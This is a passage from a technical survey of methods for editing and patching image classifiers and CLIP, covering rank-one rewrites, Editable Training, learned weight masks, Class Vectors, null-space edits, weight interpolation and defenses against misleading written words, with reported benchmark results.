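Two features of these experiments weaken the comparison. The exemplars came from many classes rather than one, which makes the task easier and omits the test that showed a difference between editing and fine-tuning in 2021. Their rewriting code also subtracted the average key before computing $C$, unlike the original method. They expect this to have little effect because the networks normalize features near most of the edited layers.

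Yang and colleagues tested rank-one edits on a different fault, in which a classifier relies on a cue that the editor wants it to ignore, as in the iPod edit. In one experiment, they planted a neural Trojan, a hidden trigger that makes a classifier return a label of the attacker's choice. They blended a faint logo into 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, or 0.1% for ImageNet, and gave those images the attacker's label. The trained network then assigned that label to almost any image with the logo. Their exemplar was one picture with the logo and the same picture without it. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and the attack's success rate.

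| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning, 1 clean image | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning, 20 clean images | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Rank-one edit of last layer, 1 pair | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Rank-one edits of chosen layers, 1 pair | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |

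Editing with one pair of images worked better than fine-tuning with 20, consistent with the results on snow and "iPod". The edits also generalized to logos that were fainter or stronger than the exemplar's, and to logos in other corners of the picture. A planted logo is an easy case, though, because it looks nearly the same every time.

Choosing which layer to edit for each fault, rather than always editing the last one, lowered the attack's success further on both datasets. On ImageNet, it also lowered accuracy by 2.28 points, compared with 1.18 for editing the last layer. Both losses are far above the 0.25% that Santurkar and colleagues allowed, so the two sets of results reflect different trade-offs between repairing faults and limiting side effects.

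A test on medical images was closer to correcting a fault that arises by accident. Some photographs of benign skin lesions in the ISIC collection include colored patches, and a classifier trained on them had learned to use the patches. Its accuracy was 87.5% on lesion images with patches and 61.5% on those without. Yang and colleagues made ten exemplars by covering the patches with healthy skin from the same picture. After their edits, accuracy was 62.5% with patches and 61.0% without. Fine-tuning on ten cleaned pictures left a gap of 21 points between the two groups.

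The score on images with patches fell by 25 points, as intended, because the classifier no longer scores points by relying on the patches. Removing that rule did not make it better at judging the lesions themselves, so it would still need better evidence before a doctor could rely on it.

### Finding the rule to change

All of these edits require a person to know what is wrong first. To map snow to road, someone has to suspect that the classifier depends on roads and recognize that snow is the problem. *Editing a Classifier* describes how the benchmark's images can also help people find such problems.

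Santurkar and colleagues also used repainting to find which classes a classifier gets wrong when one concept changes. If repainting the grass makes a classifier miss many croquet balls but hardly affects another class that often appears on grass, the rule for "croquet ball" probably includes grass. They found this link, as well as links between "groom" and dresses and between "race car" and roads. The link between race cars and roads is less surprising, but a designer might not have thought of the spurious association between grooms and dresses, which arises because grooms often stand beside brides in wedding photographs.

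Style transfer leaves artifacts in the repainted picture, and these could lower accuracy even if the classifier never used the concept. Comparing classes helps because artifacts are a less likely explanation when the same repainting lowers accuracy on one class but not another. The method can find dependence only on concepts that the segmentation network can mark, so it would miss a rule about lighting, camera angle or a faint watermark.

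After finding a rule, the designer must still decide where a change is appropriate. For the benchmark, Santurkar and colleagues removed by hand the pairs of concepts and classes in which the concept is essential to the class. Brown and colleagues explain that some combinations would be hard or impossible even for a person to classify after repainting, so an error on them would not count as a fault.

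The filtering makes the benchmark fairer, but it also removes cases where a real edit could do harm. A deployed edit applies to every image that contains the concept, including images where snow is the reason for the label. *Editing a Classifier* lists how to confine an edit to one context and how to edit several rules at once among its open questions.

The layer and other settings are also hard to choose from one example. In the benchmark, Santurkar and colleagues chose them using validation images, which the pipeline could supply in large numbers. A designer with only one altered photograph must build a validation set or rely on a default. Late layers and no mask did better in the ablations, and both case studies used the last layer without a mask. Yang and colleagues try to choose the layer from the exemplar alone.

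Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* that in earlier model editing, someone had already decided what was wrong and what the output should be. This is still true of the newest benchmark, from *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026), in which language-model agents edit classifiers using a few images that already have the desired label.

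Li and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 a vision model that might or might not be faulty, without requesting a particular edit. The agent had to find and repair any fault by editing the weights. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 sound ones alone. But the faults were technical ones that occur when a model moves to a new system, such as reversed color channels or flipped kernels, and nearly all of them had a known correction. By contrast, whether the network should use road as evidence for a car depends on where people intend to use the classifier.

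## Correcting vision transformers by single error or by class

To rewrite a rule, a user has to know which concept the classifier mishandles. Often the user has only a misclassified photograph, such as a volleyball labeled "basketball", and its correct label. From about 2020, researchers developed methods that start from such a mistake and don't require knowing its cause.

Generalization is harder to define when an edit corrects a single error. An edit that maps snow to road should improve the classification of any class of vehicle in snow, but correcting one photograph of a volleyball mistaken for a basketball has no such obvious scope. The correction could reasonably extend to other volleyballs mistaken for basketballs, to all volleyballs, or to every ball in a gym, and the photograph alone doesn't determine which. Researchers therefore measure generalization on a chosen set of similar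 images, often called neighbors, so the result depends on how they chose the set.

Most of the later methods are for vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds one extra vector called the class token. A series of blocks then updates all the vectors, and the last layer usually predicts the label from the class token. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between vectors, and a feedforward network, which processes each vector separately using two weight matrices.

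### Training a network to be easy to correct

The earliest of these methods, Editable Training, prepares a network for correction before anyone has found a mistake (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020, *Editable Neural Networks*). The correction is ordinary fine-tuning, a few gradient steps on the image the network misclassified. The earlier training makes those steps work quickly and change little else.

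Let $\theta$ be the network's weights and $\hat\theta$ the weights after at most $k$ correction steps. For an image $x$ that should have the label $y^*$, the steps reduce

$$l_e(\theta)=\max_y \log p(y\mid x,\theta)-\log p(y^*\mid x,\theta)$$

which is zero once $y^*$ is the most probable label. The training objective is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{base}}(\theta)+c_{\text{edit}}\max\big(0,\,l_e(\hat\theta)\big)+c_{\text{loc}}\,\mathbb E_{x'}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x',\theta)\,\|\,p(y\mid x',\hat\theta)\big)$$

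The first term is the usual training loss. The second penalizes the network if $k$ correction steps were not enough. The third penalizes changed predictions on other images $x'$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Each correction step is a differentiable function of the weights it starts from, so training can work backward through the steps to find weights that are easier to correct. This is a form of meta-learning, in which training improves how a network learns.

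Sinitsin and colleagues tested Editable Training on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. They made 1,000 separate edits, each assigning a random label to one test image, and measured how much the error rate on the whole test set changed. The average change was 3.8 points with plain gradient descent on an ordinary network. Using a better step rule and editing only one group of layers cut this to 1.77 points, and Editable Training cut it to 0.86, so more than half of the improvement needed no special training. The network's error rate before any edit stayed at 6.3%. A larger $c_{\text{loc}}$ reduced the average change to 0.65 points but raised the error rate before any edit to 7.19%.

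The ImageNet experiments started with trained networks and trained them further. The table shows the average change in the error rate after one edit, in percentage points. Distillation means further training to match the network's own earlier predictions, without the two editing terms.

| Network and layers edited | Original network | Distillation only | Editable Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, existing layers | 3.89 | – | 3.78 |
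| ResNet-18, added layers | 9.18 | 2.80 | 0.57 |
| DenseNet-169, existing layers | 5.20 | – | 4.47 |
| DenseNet-169, added layers | 9.05 | 1.67 | 0.96 |

The method did little for the existing layers. The large gain came from adding new layers near the output and training them to absorb edits. Even then, a drop of 0.57 points is about 285 of the 50,000 test images, which is a lot to lose for one corrected label.

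Random labels are an unusually hard test, because real corrections tend to involve labels the network already ranks as plausible. The researchers also used natural adversarial examples, unaltered photographs that classifiers nearly always get wrong. An ordinary ResNet-18 labeled fewer than 1% of them correctly, and correcting one changed its error rate by 4.54 percentage points. Editable Training reduced the change to 0.31 points, and to 0.15 (about 73 images) when the practice edits used similarly plausible labels.

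To test generalization, they paired each corrected photograph with the most similar image in the test set. After the correction, the two versions of Editable Training gave the second image the new label 86.7% and 85.9% of the time. They did not report a figure for an ordinary network. They also did not report whether the second image belonged to the new class, so some of these label changes may be unintended side effects of the correction.

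Ropinski and Kranz retested the idea in 2026 with language-model agents as the editors. The agents almost always changed only the last layer, with a rank-one update. The researchers therefore compared Editable Training, restricted to that layer, with a new version that uses the agents' kind of edit during training. This edit takes the difference between the average features of the images to change and those of the images to preserve, then adds a multiple of that difference to the new label's row of weights and subtracts the same amount from the old label's row.

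Each edit's score was its success rate minus the share of other predictions it damaged. Averaged over nine combinations of dataset, task and network, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.63 on ordinary networks, 0.71 after Editable Training and 0.74 after the new version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.60, 0.68 and 0.72. The difference between Editable Training and the new version could be due to chance.

Editable Training helped most where ordinary networks were hard to edit. It raised Opus's score from 0.33 to 0.79 on moving a bird species to another class in a vision transformer, but lowered it from 0.81 to 0.65 on correcting misclassified sketches. Regardless of the training, accuracy on the full test sets fell by 3 to 4 points after the edits.

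### Choosing which weights to change

Editable Training requires retraining the network, which its owner may not want to do. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second network, a hypernetwork, to choose which of the original network's weights a correction may change.

They first narrowed the search by fine-tuning different groups of layers on 100 volleyball pictures that a vision transformer had labeled "basketball". Changing the feedforward networks in blocks 8 to 10 gave the best trade-off between generalization and side effects, while changing attention layers disturbed unrelated predictions more. For each mislabeled image, the hypernetwork outputs a mask of zeros and ones over groups of weights in those three blocks, and fine-tuning changes only the weights marked with a one.

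Training the hypernetwork on real mistakes would take a large collection of them. The researchers made artificial ones with CutMix, which pastes a patch from one picture onto another, here covering between 5% and a third of the area. The patch shifts the classifier's predictions, and the practice task is to shift them back:

$$\min_{\psi}\ \ell\big(x;\ \theta+m\odot\Delta\theta\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_0\qquad\text{with } m=g(x;\psi)$$

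Here $g$ is the hypernetwork, $\psi$ its weights, $m$ the mask and $\Delta\theta$ the change after five gradient steps. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication, so a zero in the mask cancels the corresponding change. The loss $\ell$ compares the edited network's predictions for the patched picture with the original network's predictions for the clean one, and $\lVert m\rVert_0$ counts the selected weights. No term compares predictions on other images, so the method relies on the assumption that changing fewer weights disturbs those predictions less.

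To build a benchmark, the researchers selected the Flickr photographs on which their classifier and a stronger one disagreed most. They obtained 2,354 photographs in 16 groups, each defined by a pair of labels, such as volleyballs mistaken for basketballs or ambulances mistaken for minibuses. They added 860 generated oil paintings and 1,092 generated pictures of objects under stage lights. They corrected one image at a time and measured generalization on the rest of its group. To test for side effects, they used 2,071 images on which the classifier was already close to changing its answer, which is a much stricter test than accuracy on ordinary photographs.

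All the pictures in a photographic group have the same correct label, so an edit that only raised the score for "volleyball" could correct the whole group without changing how the network recognizes a volleyball. Santurkar and colleagues had guarded against this by testing other classes that contain the same concept. Only the two generated groups allow a similar test, because they include 22 and 32 classes that share a style.

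Most of the methods they compared corrected the given image nearly every time, but differed in how well the correction generalized and how much it disturbed other predictions. ROME, the rank-one method from language models, generalized poorly. So did LoRA, which adds low-rank changes to the attention layers, although it left other predictions mostly intact. KE and MEND, which train a hypernetwork to produce the weight change, disturbed other predictions after edits on the photographs and generalized poorly on the generated images.

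The learned mask gave the best trade-off between generalization and side effects, since no competing method did better on one without doing worse on the other. The user can adjust how much of the network to change, so the results are shown as curves. Changing 0.83% of the weights instead of 12.4% reduced both side effects and generalization. Random masks of the same size did about as well as fine-tuning with a penalty on the size of the change, and fell clearly behind the learned masks only when the edit changed less than 1.65% of the weights. Much of the benefit of larger masks may therefore come from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

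Researchers still disagree about where best to edit a vision transformer. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, found that attention layers influence predictions more than feedforward networks do. They intervened on the attention heads most responsible for an error and reported better generalization and fewer side effects than earlier methods. The two findings are compatible, since an influential layer may be a good place for a precise intervention but a bad one for general fine-tuning.

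### Moving a whole class

Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, edit how a classifier treats a whole class. They start from a network that someone has fine-tuned for a task and compare its features with those of the network before fine-tuning. For class $c$, the Class Vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$\kappa_c=\mathbb E_{x\in c}\big[f(x;\theta_{\text{ft}})\big]-\mathbb E_{x\in c}\big[f(x;\theta_{\text{pre}})\big]$$

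Here $f$ gives the features just before the last layer, $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ are the fine-tuned weights and $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ are the weights before fine-tuning. The vector is the change that fine-tuning made to the class's average feature, so subtracting it moves that average back to where it started. To make a classifier forget a class, Kim and Do subtract 1.5 times the vector, which moves the average past its starting point.

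An editor can apply the change in two ways. Steering adds the vector to an image's features while the classifier runs, without changing the weights, but only if those features are similar enough to the class average. Alternatively, the editor can train a small part of the network to produce the shifted features itself. Forgetting a class this way took one reference picture and changed only the normalization weights in the last encoder layer.

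The method can preserve accuracy on other classes only if their features barely overlap with the vector. Kim and Do argue that this low overlap follows from neural collapse, the tendency of features late in training to gather around evenly spaced class averages. Results on traffic signs support this. Steering cut accuracy on the forgotten class from 99.6% to zero, while accuracy on the others fell from 99.2% to 98.6%. Writing the change into the weights lowered accuracy on the others further, to 93.4%. The method worked less well on satellite scenes. With the change in the weights, the classifier still recognized 10% of the forgotten class, and accuracy on the others fell from 96.8% to 90.7%.

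Kim and Do also repeated the snow and "iPod" experiments. They computed one vector from snowy pictures of an object and another from ordinary pictures of it, then subtracted the difference to remove the effect of snow. Three vision transformers had recognized 53–60% of the snowy objects. Steering raised this to 70–72%, and changing the weights raised it to 73–78%. A baseline that trains the network to match target features picture by picture reached 72–75%. With about 100 test photographs, the gap between the baseline and the weight change is one to four pictures.

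In the test with written notes, changing the weights raised accuracy from 39–77% to 93–99%, compared with 88–98% for the baseline. The test was narrow because it used altered copies of pictures from only six classes.

Kim and Do criticize earlier classifier editing as computationally expensive and often dependent on object masks. Santurkar and colleagues needed a mask only to make the exemplar, and their weight update worked better without one. Class Vectors don't use masks, because the snowy and ordinary pictures don't have to match location by location. The criticism about computation applies better to the 2024 hypernetwork, which took about nine hours to train, than to rewriting one layer from one pair of images.

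Class Vectors also need reference pictures from each class they correct. In the snow experiment, the weight change used reference pictures from every class tested, whereas rewriting with the police van exemplar improved classes from which it had used no pictures.

### Confining the change to unused directions

Rewriting protects common keys by penalizing large changes to them. *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces this penalty with a strict rule for medical image classifiers. An edit may act only along directions that a sample of correctly classified training pictures, called anchors, does not use. *X-Edit* uses 500 anchors by default.

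To find the layers that matter for an error, the method adds noise to the picture's patches, restores the clean activity of one feedforward network at a time, and measures how much the probability of the correct label recovers. It then edits the three layers with the largest recovery.

In each of these layers, the columns of $K_0$ are the keys of the anchor pictures. These keys have almost no component along the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ whose eigenvalues are near zero. Let $\hat U$ have these eigenvectors as its columns. Then $P=\hat U\hat U^{\top}$ keeps only the part of a key that lies along them. A weight change of the form $\Delta W P$ therefore barely changes the layer's output for the anchors, because $PK_0\approx 0$.

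Let $K_1$ hold the keys of the new errors, $K_p$ those of errors corrected earlier, and $R$ the changes in output that the new errors need. The best update then has a closed formula:

$$\Delta W=R\,K_1^{\top}P\,\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I\big)^{-1},\qquad W_{\text{new}}=W+\Delta W P$$

The term with $K_p$ discourages the update from undoing earlier corrections. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes. For a first edit with a single key $k$, the formula simplifies, and the output for that key moves by the fraction

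$$\frac{\lVert Pk\rVert^2}{1+\lVert Pk\rVert^2}$$

of the requested change. In the two-feature layer used earlier, suppose the anchors use only the first feature. An error with the key $(1,3)$ then gets 90% of its correction, all of it through the second feature, and one with the key $(1,1)$ gets half. An error with the key $(1,0)$ gets none, because it looks just like the anchors to that layer.

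Liu and colleagues corrected errors on six medical tasks and compared the results with those of fine-tuning and the learned mask from 2024. Each cell gives the number of errors fixed and the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Task (test images) | Fine-tuning | Learned mask | X-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (3,421) | 14 of 14, −0.94 | 12 of 14, −3.27 | 14 of 14, −0.36 |
| Skin lesions (2,005) | 93 of 93, −4.04 | 77 of 93, −28.38 | 92 of 93, −1.00 |
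| Abdominal organs (17,778) | 3 of 3, −0.03 | 3 of 3, +0.06 | 3 of 3, +0.23 |
| Retina (400) | 38 of 38, −3.50 | 27 of 38, −9.25 | 38 of 38, −0.50 |
| Liver scarring, stage 4 or not (141) | 11 of 11, −29.8 | 6 of 11, −33.33 | 11 of 11, −5.68 |
| Liver scarring, stage 1 or not (141) | 8 of 8, −56.74 | 1 of 8, 0.00 | 8 of 8, −4.25 |

X-Edit fixed nearly every error and usually did far less damage. The comparison puts the learned mask at a disadvantage, because its designers had limited it to one correction at a time and here it had to make up to 93 in the same network.

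The losses on the liver tasks are more serious than they look as percentages. A drop of 5.68 points on 141 images means eight new mistakes for 11 corrections. The projection can't prevent these mistakes, because it protects only the anchors and inputs like them. It also covers only the class token's keys. The patch vectors pass through the same edited weights, and later attention layers can carry changes from them into the class token.

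Liu and colleagues did not test whether a correction carries over to similar errors. If corrections carried over widely, test accuracy should have risen, but it fell in five of the six tasks. A null-space edit may avoid disturbing other images partly by applying to very few of them.

### Repairing the cause of many errors

Correcting errors one at a time makes little sense if they all have the same technical cause. Li and colleagues tested an agent that looked for such causes in faulty vision models. It could read all the weights and run the model at most 50 times on a small pool of images, but could not use gradients. It had to name the cause as well as repair it.

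The agent's best evidence came from batch normalization layers, which store the average and spread of each feature during training. It could compare these figures with its own measurements and look for the first layer where they disagreed. If it found, for example, that a file conversion had flipped a layer's kernels, it flipped them back. This kind of repair works on every image because it restores the original network. Repairs succeeded in 115 of the 124 runs with a correct diagnosis and in none of the 13 with a wrong one.

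The vision transformer doesn't store these statistics. In one experiment with it, the agent repaired 4 of 12 faulty models and declared another 4 sound. When the researchers supplied the statistics from a working copy, it repaired 8 and declared none sound.

The agent also did poorly on an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in a picture. It repaired only 7 of 15 faulty detectors, correcting all six faults in how the detector reports its boxes and scores but only one of the nine faults deeper in the network. The detector's batch normalization layers store statistics that don't match its own activity even when it works properly. Li and colleagues suspect that the mismatch misled the agent, though they did not test this directly. In one run, the agent used 36 of its 50 calls without finding six layers of flipped kernels, then made a repair for a fault that did not exist.

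The researchers, who knew the types of fault, afterward wrote a script that found those six layers. On the segmentation and detection models, the script repaired 30 of 48 faults and the agent repaired 33. The agent did much better on five new types of fault that the script did not cover, repairing all 15 models while the script repaired 4.

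## Patching CLIP by further training

CLIP can be weak on a whole kind of picture, not just one photograph or class. OpenAI's largest original CLIP model matches the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs, but on handwritten digits it does worse than a very simple classifier, logistic regression on the raw pixels. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tried to repair such weaknesses without lowering accuracy on tasks the model already does well. They called this patching, after the software term.

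PAINT (Patching with Interpolation) trains CLIP further on labeled examples and then mixes the old weights with the new ones. It changes every weight in the image encoder, so it restricts the change far less than a rank-one update does. Researchers who mainly wanted to stop written words from misleading CLIP allowed much less to change, in one case a single vector.

### Training without a new classifier

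Fine-tuning usually makes CLIP less flexible. The common method adds a final layer with one row of weights per class, so the resulting model can only sort images into those classes.

PAINT adds no layer. For a set of traffic signs, the text encoder embeds the name of each sign once, and these embeddings serve as the classifier throughout training. The probability of label $i$ is

$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(x,t_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(x,t_j)/\tau\big)}$$

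where $x$ is the image embedding, $t_i$ the embedding of the $i$-th name, and $\tau$ a number learned by CLIP that sets how much small differences in similarity count. Training changes only the image encoder, so that pictures of a sign move toward its name. Ilharco and colleagues compared this with training a new last layer on digits, satellite images and scenes, and found almost no difference in accuracy.

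Since the text encoder does not change, a user can still give the patched model any list of labels. Researchers can therefore also test whether a patch helps with classes that were not in the training data.

### Mixing the old and new weights

After fine-tuning, PAINT computes a weighted average of the two sets of weights:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

If training moved some weight from 0.20 to 0.28, then with $\alpha=0.5$ the patched model uses 0.24. The same $\alpha$ applies to every weight.

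The table shows the effect on ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model whose image encoder is a vision transformer. The new task is reading digits in photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet represents the tasks the model already does adequately.

| $\alpha$ | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original CLIP) | 31.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.25 | 78.3% | 62.8% |
| 0.5 | 95.2% | 60.5% |
| 0.75 | 97.0% | 55.0% |
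| 1 (fine-tuned) | 97.2% | 47.2% |

Fine-tuning alone lowered ImageNet accuracy by 16.2 points. A model halfway between the original and the fine-tuned one kept nearly all of the gain on house numbers and lost only 2.9 points on ImageNet. The method works because the gain comes early on the path from the original model to the fine-tuned one, and most of the loss comes late.

A simplified example shows how averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models can preserve accuracy on both tasks. Suppose the right label's lead over its closest rival changed linearly as the weights moved from the original model to the fine-tuned one. On a photograph of a dog, the right label leads by 3 in the original model and trails by 1 after fine-tuning. On a house number, it trails by 1 at first and leads by 5 afterward. Halfway between the two models, the leads are 1 and 2, so the mixed model gets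 both pictures right. Real networks are not linear in their weights, so the mixture could be worse than either model, but researchers have often found high accuracy all along the line between two networks that share part of their training.

Ilharco and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ in steps of 0.05 and kept the one with the best average accuracy on held-out images from the new task and ImageNet. This rule accepts a one-point loss on ImageNet for any gain of more than one point on the new task. In the table, it would pick a value near 0.5. Someone who cared more about ImageNet could use 0.25 instead, without retraining the model, and gain 46.8 points on house numbers while losing 0.6 on ImageNet.

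The main advantage of mixing is that the trade-off can be changed without more training. Stopping the training early, lowering the learning rate or penalizing movement away from the old weights gave similar trade-offs, but each new trade-off needed another training run. A more complex penalty, which protects the weights that mattered most in the original training, did slightly better than mixing on digits and satellite images and worse on scenes. It also requires the original training data, which OpenAI has not released for its CLIP models, so the researchers had to test it on an open reproduction.

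### Nine tasks and several model sizes

The main results are for ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model. Ilharco and colleagues patched it separately on nine tasks, including recognizing car models, textures and traffic signs, classifying satellite images, and estimating the distance to the nearest vehicle. Each time, accuracy on the patched task rose by 15 to 60 percentage points, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point.

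PAINT was tested on nine tasks chosen because CLIP had room to improve on them. On each, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's own features beat zero-shot classification by more than 10 points. The training sets were also large, from 3,384 images for textures to 68,257 for house numbers. PAINT therefore shows how much a model can learn from plenty of data while its other behavior changes little, but not how much it can learn from one to ten examples, as the rewriting methods tried to do.

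Larger models were easier to patch. The researchers compared each patched model with two specialists, one tuned for the new task and one for the old, and the performance gap shrank as the models grew. Fine-tuning also changed the direction of the weights less in larger models, which fits the idea that a bigger network's weights need to change less to learn the same data. The four ResNet versions of CLIP were harder to patch than vision transformers of similar size, though they too became easier with scale.

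The results were similar, and the best $\alpha$ hardly changed, when the old task was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of food photographs or another small object set instead of ImageNet. This suggests that the findings hold for ordinary photographs. But CLIP already does well on all of these sets, and they give little evidence about rarer abilities, such as reading a shop sign.

The gap in testing matters more for PAINT than for rewriting or X-Edit, which restrict the directions of the change in advance. A PAINT patch is local only in its behavior, because it changes the weights used to recognize dogs along with those used to recognize house numbers. The procedure does not predict which other abilities will get worse, so a user can find out only by testing them.

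### Patching the same model again

A single model may need several patches. Ilharco and colleagues compared three ways of applying all nine.

Training on all nine datasets together worked best. For ViT-L/14, it raised the average of old-task and new-task accuracy by 15.8 points, only half a point less than using a separate specialist model for each task. A patched ViT-B/32 scored 6.1 points higher on this average than an unpatched ViT-L/14, which does about 12 times as much computation per image.

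Patching on one task after another came close to this for large models. For ViT-B/32, it raised the average by 11 points, while fine-tuning in sequence without mixing lowered it by 4.6. Some forgetting remained, and the gap between the patched model and the specialists grew with each added task, much as repeated rank-one edits degrade earlier ones.

The weakest option was to fine-tune nine copies in parallel and average their weights. This is close to adding up separate edits to an image generator, which Wang and colleagues judged only by eye. Measurements on CLIP suggest that the choice of mixing strengths is part of the problem. With digits and satellite images as the new tasks, the average accuracy of ViT-L/14 on these and ImageNet rose from 70.7% to 86.9% when the two fine-tuned copies got equal weight. Trying every combination of two strengths raised it to 90.9%, but with nine tasks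 there are far too many combinations to try.

### Classes that were not in the training data

To measure generalization, the researchers split the classes of each dataset into random halves, patched ViT-L/14 on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the unseen half rose in all nine datasets, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. It rose 16.1 points on house numbers, 8.7 on handwritten digits and 7.3 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The smallest gain, 0.8 points, was on RESISC45, a more varied satellite set.

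This differs greatly from the classifier experiments of Santurkar and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on a few exemplars from one class usually added errors in other classes. The data probably explains much of the difference. Half a dataset contains thousands of pictures from several classes, so raising the score of a single class would not reduce the training error for long. The fixed text embeddings may also help, because an encoder that learns to place satellite pictures of forests near the word "forest" may place pictures of rivers nearer to "river" too.

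A weakness of this test is that each half is a separate task with its own list of labels, so the patched model never had to choose between a class it had trained on and one it had not. Original CLIP scored 79.9% on the unseen half of EuroSAT and 60.2% on the whole set, because the shorter list is easier. The test therefore could not show whether patching made the model give the trained labels too often, as fine-tuning did with the van on snow.

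Ilharco and colleagues also patched the model on one dataset and tested it on a related one.

| Patched on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | House numbers | 58.6% | 68.9% |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 76.4% | 93.2% |
| EuroSAT | RESISC45 | 71.0% | 69.7% |
| RESISC45 | EuroSAT | 60.2% | 70.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Traffic signs (MTSD) | 19.3% | 30.8% |
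| Traffic signs (MTSD) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 50.6% | 69.8% |

Patches also transferred slightly between handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, which share no classes but look alike. The only transfer that failed was from EuroSAT to RESISC45, where accuracy fell by 1.3 points. EuroSAT has 10 classes and RESISC45 has 45, so training on the narrower set may have taught the encoder distinctions that the broader one doesn't need. The digit results fit this pattern, since training on house numbers, which vary in color, font and background, helped more than training on plain handwriting. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and list understanding which datasets patch well as an open problem.

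The clearest transfer was in counting. The model trained on computer-made scenes with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects and was then tested on scenes with 3, 7 or 10. Its accuracy on the test scenes rose from 59% to over 99%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The model had to choose among only three numbers, but two of them were outside the range it had trained on.

### Training CLIP on misleading words

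The same procedure can reduce the effect of typographic attacks. Ilharco and colleagues took photographs from SUN397, a collection covering 397 kinds of scene, and printed a wrong class name on each one in a random font, size, color and position. They fine-tuned CLIP to give the true label and mixed the weights as before.

For the test, colleagues wrote words on sticky notes, stuck them on objects and took 110 photographs. One shows calipers labeled "ruler", and another shows an artichoke labeled "pineapple". None of the objects or written words was among the 397 scene classes. For each photograph, the model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

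Patching raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on images with notes by 41 percentage points and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. Its accuracy on images with notes must therefore have been 59% or lower before patching. The notes misled larger models more often than smaller ones, but patching also helped the larger models more.

The gain is broader than that of the rank-one edit that made CLIP treat "iPod" as blank paper, because the training images contained hundreds of names rather than one. The test is also easy because it offers only two options. The model has to match an artichoke to "artichoke" better than to "pineapple", but never has to pick the right name from a long list. ImageNet accuracy is a poor check on whether the patched model can still read, since few ImageNet labels depend on reading.

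### Projecting out the spelling

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, left both encoders unchanged and changed how their output is processed. They first asked whether CLIP's ability to read is separate from its ability to recognize things.

Some evidence suggested that CLIP mixes written words with the things they name. When the researchers replaced the text class names with images of the same words, the image encoder alone matched 15.58% of scene photographs to the right word, far above chance. Other evidence suggested that CLIP can separate the two. Given an image of a word, it found the matching string in a list of 20,000 for 76.38% of real words and 61.77% of nonsense strings. Nonsense strings have no meaning, so CLIP must be able to process letters as letters.

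If part of the embedding encodes spelling, one can remove that part. Suppose an embedding has only three features, for looking like a mug, looking like a desk, and containing the written word "desk". A picture of a mug with a "desk" note on it has the embedding $(0.6,\,0,\,0.8)$. The text "mug" has the embedding $(1,\,0,\,0)$. The text "desk" has the embedding $(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$, since captions with that word accompany both desks and signs that mention desks. The picture's cosine similarity is 0.6 with "mug" and 0.64 with "desk", so CLIP labels it "desk". Without the third feature, the similarities become 1 and 0, and CLIP labels it "mug".

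In the real embedding, no single feature holds spelling, so Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix $W$ that maps the 512 numbers of each embedding to 256. The program multiplies image and text embeddings by $W$ before comparing them. Each training example contained a photograph, its class name, a random word as text, a picture of that word, and the photograph with the word printed on it. For the version they called "forget to spell", they started from the objective

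$$L_{\text{forget}}=L_1+L_2+L_6-L_3-L_4-L_5+\gamma\,\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$$

Each $L$ is low when $W$ places the members of a certain kind of pair close together. $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_6$ cover pairs with the same content, such as a photograph and its class name. $L_3$, $L_4$ and $L_5$ cover pairs with the same spelling, such as a picture of a word and the word as text. These spelling terms have minus signs, so training $W$ pushes their pairs apart. The final version kept only $L_5$ from the spelling group.

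The last term keeps the rows of $W$ close to length one and nearly perpendicular to each other. A matrix that meets both conditions exactly discards some directions and leaves distances within the others unchanged. Without this term, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell to 12.89%.

After this training, ViT-B/32's accuracy rose from 33.04% to 40.62% on ImageNet pictures with a word printed on them, but fell from 56.72% to 50.37% on clean ones. On 180 photographs of 20 objects with handwritten notes, it rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. The training used only printed text, so the effect carried over to handwriting.

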